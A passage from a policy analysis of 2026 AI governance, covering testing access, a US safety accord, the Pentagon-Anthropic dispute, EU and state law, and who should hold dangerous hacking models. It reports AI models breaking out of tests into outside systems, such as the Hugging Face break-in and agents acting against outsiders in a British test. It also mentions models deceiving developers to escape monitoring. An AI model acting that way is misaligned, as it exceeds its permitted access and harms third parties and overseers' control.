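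Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model tests while agencies carried out the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### British testers lose access and regain it

A September request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director prompted Conner's question about foreign governments. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *Politico* broke the story, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

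Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official explaining that the developers were American companies and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". UK AISI nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, which is consistent with the policy if American testers had seen Astra first.

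Anthropic had already withheld its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK. It told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the refusal, reported in September, as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Three months earlier, in June, Project Glasswing had taken in organisations from more than 15 countries.

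British testers could still use the public Fable 5.1, as any customer can. But its filters would have stopped them from measuring the underlying model's full hacking ability, which is what a government most needs to know about such a model. Anthropic would also have learned less about its own weaknesses by shutting out its most successful outside attacker.

The exclusion did not last long. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, though The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By November UK AISI had also tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 before its release, which is better evidence that the restriction had eased. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited the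 access to weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including a meeting hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

A country can lose access the same way its minister won it, through diplomacy. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has money and expert testers, but no frontier developer of its own that it could restrict in return.

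### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed an AI safety accord with six companies on 29 September, though he had dismissed fears about AI earlier that month. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and has no legal force.

The accord fills a gap that the June order left, because it deals with how companies control models inside their own organisations. On 3 December officials met representatives of the six signatories, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set:

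| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that check models' alignment and keep them from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

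The wording about unexpected systems plainly refers to the summer's break-ins. Each company will hire its own auditor, and its own board will judge its compliance, so the value of the audits depends heavily on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. The White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline, but after the events of June a signatory might reasonably worry about one.

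### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While some officials were arranging early access to Anthropic's models, others were trying to keep those models out of military supply chains. The dispute was over the terms on which the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude. It began in February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had used Mythos Preview.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. It is meant to protect the military from suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying.

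The government argues that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own rules. It also argues on technical grounds that, because Anthropic trains Claude and can influence how it behaves, a commander who depends on the model might find that it refuses a task or has changed since the last operation.

Anthropic answers that its two limits are narrow. Amodei argued in February that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. In court, the company also argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said.

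The courts have disagreed, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

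Neither ruling forces Anthropic to drop its limits. A developer may still refuse to sell a model for certain uses, but the government may then be able to exclude it from defence work, including work for other contractors. Anthropic's refusal also did little to keep AI from the military. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google all signed agreements to supply the military with AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Anthropic was one of several suppliers, so it lacked the leverage a sole supplier would have had to hold out for its terms.

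The main safety advantage of keeping the weights is that the developer can still change the model or switch it off. The Commerce Department relied on this in June, when it had Anthropic cut off every foreign user within hours. In the Pentagon case, the government treats this control as the danger. The appeals court's reasoning therefore gives any military that accepts it a reason to prefer models it can run and modify by itself, which the developer can no longer control.

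### Europe's statute

In the United States, the June order, the accord and the September request all depend on what the current president wants. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a law with published triggers and penalties. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Frontier models are well past that threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

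The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the leading developers, whose turnover exceeds €500 million, the 3% limit applies.

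The break-ins during tests are the Commission's first hard case. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and regulators could argue that these tests qualify as such because the models entered real companies' computers. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing that a developer deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and these developers thought their exercises were sealed off. The exemption applies most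 clearly to OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release, and less clearly to models that were already on sale when the tests went wrong.

If the exemption holds, Europe's strongest powers begin when a model reaches the market, but the known harm from unreleased models in 2026 happened before that point. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model may not count as being on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes, it isn't essential to a product, and it doesn't affect people's rights.

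### State laws on internal use

Two American states regulate internal use directly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including risks from using their own models internally and the risk that a model used this way gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

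New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring its text close to California's. The amended law has similar requirements for frameworks and internal use, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
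|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

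A fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size. The state laws work mostly by requiring a developer to publish a framework describing what it does and making it illegal for the developer to break it. This gives Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks a legal weight they lacked when they were purely voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even the Hugging Face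 break-in probably did not meet the definition of a reportable incident.

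## Who should hold such models

Under the laws and orders of 2026, officials can delay a model's release, restrict its customers or fine its developer, but the developer keeps control of the weights. Some critics want to give the weights to someone else, and others want to make sure that nobody has a model this dangerous.

Holding a model means keeping its weights and deciding who may use it, and different parties can do each. In late June 2026, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 while the US government approved the organisations that could use it.

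The main candidates are the developer, a national government, many holders at once, an international body, and nobody. Five questions help compare them. Could the holder abuse the model? Could someone steal it, or could it escape? How soon would defenders benefit? Who could overrule the holder? Would the arrangement speed up or slow down the race between developers?

### The developer, under outside rules

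Anthropic wants developers to keep their models, but it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear procedures. In October it was promoting a draft bill on the subject. The journalist Spencer Ackerman writes in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the draft would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

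A threshold for one special power does not make smaller harms legal, and California's law defines a catastrophe with the same numbers, so Ackerman is unfair to mock this threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. It could still be a poor fit for hacking. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $500,000 each, the total would be $500 million, half the $1 billion limit.

The main arguments for leaving such a model with its developer are competence and speed. The developer's engineers know the model better than anyone else, and they can fix a flaw in its safeguards for every user at once. Mozilla had repaired Firefox within two weeks of Project Glasswing's start, while the US government took about two months just to finish its framework for reviewing models.

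Adam Thierer makes a broader argument for private ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer thinks people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who part-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer would rather deal with AI's risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. This argument fits the AI industry as a whole better than a restricted model. A few Anthropic employees chose Glasswing's partners, and no competitor could yet offer the excluded organisations an equivalent.

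Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in April, objects that the public was safe only because one company, Anthropic, chose restraint: "No government could have stopped the company if it had chosen otherwise." The next developer to build such a model might sell it to everyone or publish the weights, and Anthropic's judgment, even if it was good, would not prevent that.

Part of this objection is out of date. In June the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market within hours, and in August the European Commission gained the power to do the same in Europe. But the American order rested on a disputed reading of export law, and neither government has clear authority over a model that a company uses only internally. An executive could still misuse such a model, or the model could break into other companies' systems during a test, before any official knew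 it existed.

Restricted access also affects the race between countries. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that Chinese and Russian organisations cannot use the model to protect themselves, and that their governments may fear attacks by those who have it. That gives Chinese developers more reason to catch up, but also gives China more reason to negotiate. European allies were uneasy too, because a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

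### A national government

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues for public ownership. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the strongest AI systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes. Governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons, nor do they rely on competition to keep those weapons safe. Daalder asks why they should treat AI differently when its own builders call it comparably dangerous.

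The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have also used the nuclear comparison to argue for nationalising parts of the industry. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* replies that a state can fence off a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, but cannot fence off code and know-how that have already spread around the world.

The reply is right about old models and partly wrong about new ones. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Just Security observes that a handful of companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, make the chips and the equipment behind them. A government could probably find every large training project on its own territory. But it could not keep the resulting capability exclusive for as long as the US kept the atomic bomb. If the US government had taken over every American frontier developer in April 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that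 anyone can download, would still have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits four months later.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because a hacking model can be used for defence. A hospital could use one to find flaws in its own software, so locking the model away hurts people it could protect. Nuclear power is a closer match because it is useful as well as dangerous. Private companies own most American reactors, but they need a federal licence and must accept inspections. The nuclear analogy therefore supports licensing at least as well as it supports state ownership.

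Licensing can be slow. PJ Media's *Who Should Control AI's Most Disruptive Tools?* calls the American system for nuclear power a disaster because regulators took so long over permits. It also describes entrepreneur Charles Jennings's proposal to send every frontier model through a national AI laboratory with expert staff and the power to refuse a release, much as new drugs go through the Food and Drug Administration. A year-long review delays a treatment when the product is a drug, but for a model it would also outlast the first developer's lead, and defenders would get the model after attackers had an equivalent. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has opposed giving the government "command-and-control powers" over AI development.

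A government might protect the weights better than a company because national security agencies would help from the start. But those agencies have lost dangerous tools before. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but in May criminals or state hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England.

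Even before the theft, the NSA had left Windows users exposed by keeping the flaw secret so that it could spy on others. A government with its own hacking model would have to choose thousands of times whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. The United States has a formal process for making this choice, but agencies that want to use the flaws take part in the decision. Anthropic has less reason to keep flaws secret, since it does not run spying operations and gains publicity from reporting what it finds.

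Nor would government ownership prevent escapes. Public officials were running the British test in July in which agents took unauthorised action against outsiders.

In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which may influence how far the US government goes. The name covers AI in general, because Trump had just told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials responsible for consumer protection, military technology and the federal workforce. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do.

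The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies and does not hold models, but its design gives some idea of what a government holder might look like. According to Trump's announcement, printed in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), the Force reports to him and his chief of staff and has the task of keeping America in the lead. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A holder with that aim would probably speed up the race. The official who decided how cautiously to use a model would also oversee the spies who wanted to use it.

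Voters, courts and Congress can overrule a president, which is more than customers can do to a company. But they are much slower, and they can't object to a classified project they don't know about. A leader who misused the model would also have police and soldiers, which no company has.

Daalder proposes that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish but which would avoid some of these problems. The EU has shown more interest in regulation than the United States and has no spy agency comparable to the NSA. Cost is one obstacle. Daalder mentioned estimates that Anthropic's sale of shares might raise a trillion dollars or more, several times the EU's annual budget. The US government would also be very unlikely to let a foreign power buy the weights, since in June it would not let foreigners send questions to Fable 5.

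### Many holders

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns instead that export controls and restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Officials can use safety reviews to punish a company they dislike, and countries that rely on American models can lose access at any moment. The paper, from a foreign policy institute, also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairing software. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027, seven times the value of the credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing's partners.

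The institute expected an open model with Mythos-like skills within a year. Less than two months later, GLM-5.3 came close to that level at building exploits, which supports the claim that restrictions gain little time. The Stimson Center nevertheless concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, and it does not ask Anthropic to publish the weights. It objects to making restriction the permanent policy.

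Broad access does not require open weights, since a developer can sell everyone access to a model and keep the ability to withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, no single holder can use the model to dominate the others, but nobody can overrule how any of them uses it. Theft also stops being a concern, because anyone can download the weights.

The main attraction of making a model widely available is that defenders could start using it at once, but so could attackers. According to Just Security, hackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities. Building an exploit used to take an expert considerable time, so most flaws were not worth exploiting. Suppose software makers have yet to fix 10,000 flaws, and attackers exploit 5 percent of them, or 500. If the model made exploits easy enough to build that the share rose to 20 percent, attackers would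 exploit 2,000. To get back to 500, defenders would have to fix 7,500 of the 10,000 flaws. The best-funded software makers might manage this, but open-source maintainers, who already have a long backlog of unrepaired flaws, almost certainly could not.

Immediate open release is therefore a bad choice for a model with a large lead in building exploits. The case for it gets stronger as the lead shrinks, though less so in biology, where a fix may never come.

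Publishing weights also lets followers build on the leader's work and catch up sooner, but it gives the leader less to gain from being first. It is unclear which effect on the race would be larger. Chinese companies that publish weights have kept training new models as fast as they can, which suggests that publishing weights does not by itself slow developers down.

### An international body or a joint project

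Countries without a frontier developer have the clearest reason to want a shared one. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* presented a blueprint by Yoshua Bengio and others for a joint project among mid-sized economies. The paper warned that countries unable to build their own advanced models would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". The 2026 American restrictions on foreign users and British testers made that warning look well founded.

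A joint project could be harder to abuse than a national one, because the members would watch one another. It might also help defenders whom Anthropic left out, such as the European banks that had no access in April. But more people from more countries would have access to the weights, and the members would have to agree on every important decision. If eight governments each had a veto and each independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a partner, the chance that all eight would approve would be only 43 percent (0.9⁸). Majority voting would be faster, but a country might have to accept the release of a model it considered dangerous.

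The project would also start behind, and until it caught up it would have no dangerous model to control. It would need chips that American export rules can restrict. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, another strong team usually makes the leaders less careful. A joint project would avoid this if its members refused to cut precautions to win, but voters might then ask why they were paying for a model that was always second best. Governments are also spending on their own companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada is investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian developer Cohere.

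A more ambitious plan would put all the most dangerous models under one international authority. Daalder recalls the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and which quickly failed. In Daalder's account, it required the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage on a promise that every other country would comply. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Both the United States and China would have to agree to a similar plan for AI, and inspectors would have to search for factories and also for computer files.

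*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rival states will not share control and relies on deterrence instead. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would have good reason to stop it. They could spy on the project, sabotage its training with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try for domination. The strategy calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It also recommends keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and it warns that a secret national crash programme, meant to succeed before rivals could sabotage it, would provoke them to do so.

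One advantage of deterrence is that nobody has to hand over a model. But it depends on rivals seeing a dangerous project in time and agreeing on what counts as one. Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. Spies might know more, but a government that misjudged a rival's progress could attack an ordinary research project or wait too long. Because the strategy is about conflict between great powers, it also offers little help in deciding which hospitals should get Mythos. Nor does bombing a data centre remove weights that people have already downloaded.

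On 9 November 2026, France, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which had more modest aims. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes the call's statement that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signers promised to develop common tests, publish non-sensitive results in one public collection, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to let independent experts test their models and to build ways to shut the models down.

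None of this transfers control of a model, and the Paris Call is voluntary. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow up.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He was worried about power moving from governments to a few companies and people. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the plan.

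dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to enforce the Paris Call by making agreement with its principles a condition for selling in their markets. By the time of the Barbados summit, he counted 18 heads of state and government among its signers. Such a condition might work on companies with many foreign customers, but a company that used its best model only for its own research would have less to lose.

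### Nobody

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most powerful models altogether. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to prohibit *superintelligence*, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written rules, and seek similar bans abroad. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

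The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. At first it included AI that could match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill, the AI had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also included AI that could destroy humanity or take power from it.

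This narrower definition matters less than it seems to, because the bill also bans "precursors". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said that today's models can do both. The article concludes that the bill would outlaw the models frontier companies already have. That seems right, and some supporters would welcome it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

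An effective worldwide ban would do best on several of the five questions. If nobody trains a model, executives and presidents cannot abuse it and thieves cannot steal it. A ban on internal use would also have prevented the break-ins of 2026, while most proposals about release would not have.

A ban would be hard to enforce on models that already exist. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it could not search every disk in the world. Kimi K3's weights would fit on one ordinary two-terabyte hard drive, though running them takes far more equipment. If only Americans obeyed the ban, Mozilla would lose Mythos while a criminal abroad could still use GLM-5.3. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, adds that a ban would give up medical and scientific advances. How much that loss matters depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe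 is, and someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent will accept large losses to avoid it.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. One advantage of a pause is that lawmakers can end it when safety research improves, but it doesn't solve the problem of Chinese developers, who were only about three months behind in early December. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

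In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The bill might attract some Republicans, but someone would have to measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but the estimate was very uncertain. If Congress set the limit at double the old pace, nobody could say with confidence whether the company had crossed it.

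### Combining private development with public control

| Holder | Abuse | Theft and escape | Help for defenders | Who can overrule | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible, but without police or soldiers | Several escapes in 2026 | Days, for chosen partners | Governments, if they know about the model | Competition continues |
| National government | Possible, with the state's full power | Better guards, but a history of leaks | Probably after officials have used it | Courts, legislators, voters | States race one another |
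| Many, with open weights | Any user can misuse it | Already out | Immediate, if they can make repairs | Nobody | Followers catch up sooner |
| International body | Harder, because members watch one another | More countries with access | Slower, but in more countries | Member states | Slower only if the leaders join |
| Nobody | None, if enforcement works | Only copies that already exist | None from banned models | Legislators | Stops where the ban applies |

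Developers can generally act faster than governments but are subject to weaker oversight. Several proposals therefore leave the weights with the developer and give public officials a limited veto.

Just Security's April article proposes one such power. Governments would license training that used more than a set amount of computing power, and a regulator would test each model before its developer could release it widely. The regulator could stop the release if the model crossed a legal threshold for serious harm. A similar Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would fine a company at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without federal testing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That is at least $365 million a year, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bill would also have officials prepare options for superintelligence,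 including nationalisation.

Another way to mix public and private control is for the government to buy part of a company. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and mentions reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. A small stake without votes would share the profits with the public but give it no say over who uses a dangerous model. It might also make officials less willing to block a release, because the government would lose money if the release were blocked.

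Statutory review addresses Just Security's complaint about relying on one company's restraint. It also addresses some of the objections to government control, since the regulator would not need to hold a copy of the weights or have a say in the company's research. The Stimson Center's worry about political punishment remains. In June officials withdrew Anthropic's models without publishing their reasons, while another part of the government was in court with the company. A law could require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge. Regulators could publish the standard a model has to meet and keep only the test questions secret.

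The same law could set rules for restricted access. An independent body could hear appeals from rejected applicants and check the confidential partner lists against published criteria. If the company could admit partners immediately and the body reviewed its choices afterwards, this would barely delay the launch of a programme like Glasswing.

Internal use is harder to cover. Just Security proposes keeping regulators out of training and testing, to avoid holding back innovation, and involving them only when a developer seeks a broad release. Under that rule, a regulator might not have looked at Mythos Preview while only Glasswing's partners had it, and would have had no reason to examine the OpenAI research model that helped attack Hugging Face. Requiring approval for every experiment would be impractical. A lighter rule could require companies to tell the regulator when staff start using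 a model above a set capability, report any break-in within days, and stop a test when ordered to. The regulator would also need inspectors who could visit uninvited, because a company that wanted to hide a model would not report it.

Foreign open-weight models are a problem for every version of this plan. An American regulator can delay Fable but not GLM, and if the delay is long, customers and attackers will both use GLM. Reviews therefore have to be short, probably weeks rather than months, unless China adopts similar rules. Macron's condition for market access could put some pressure on foreign companies that want to sell their models in Europe, but it would not stop anyone from downloading the weights from a server in a country that had not agreed to it.
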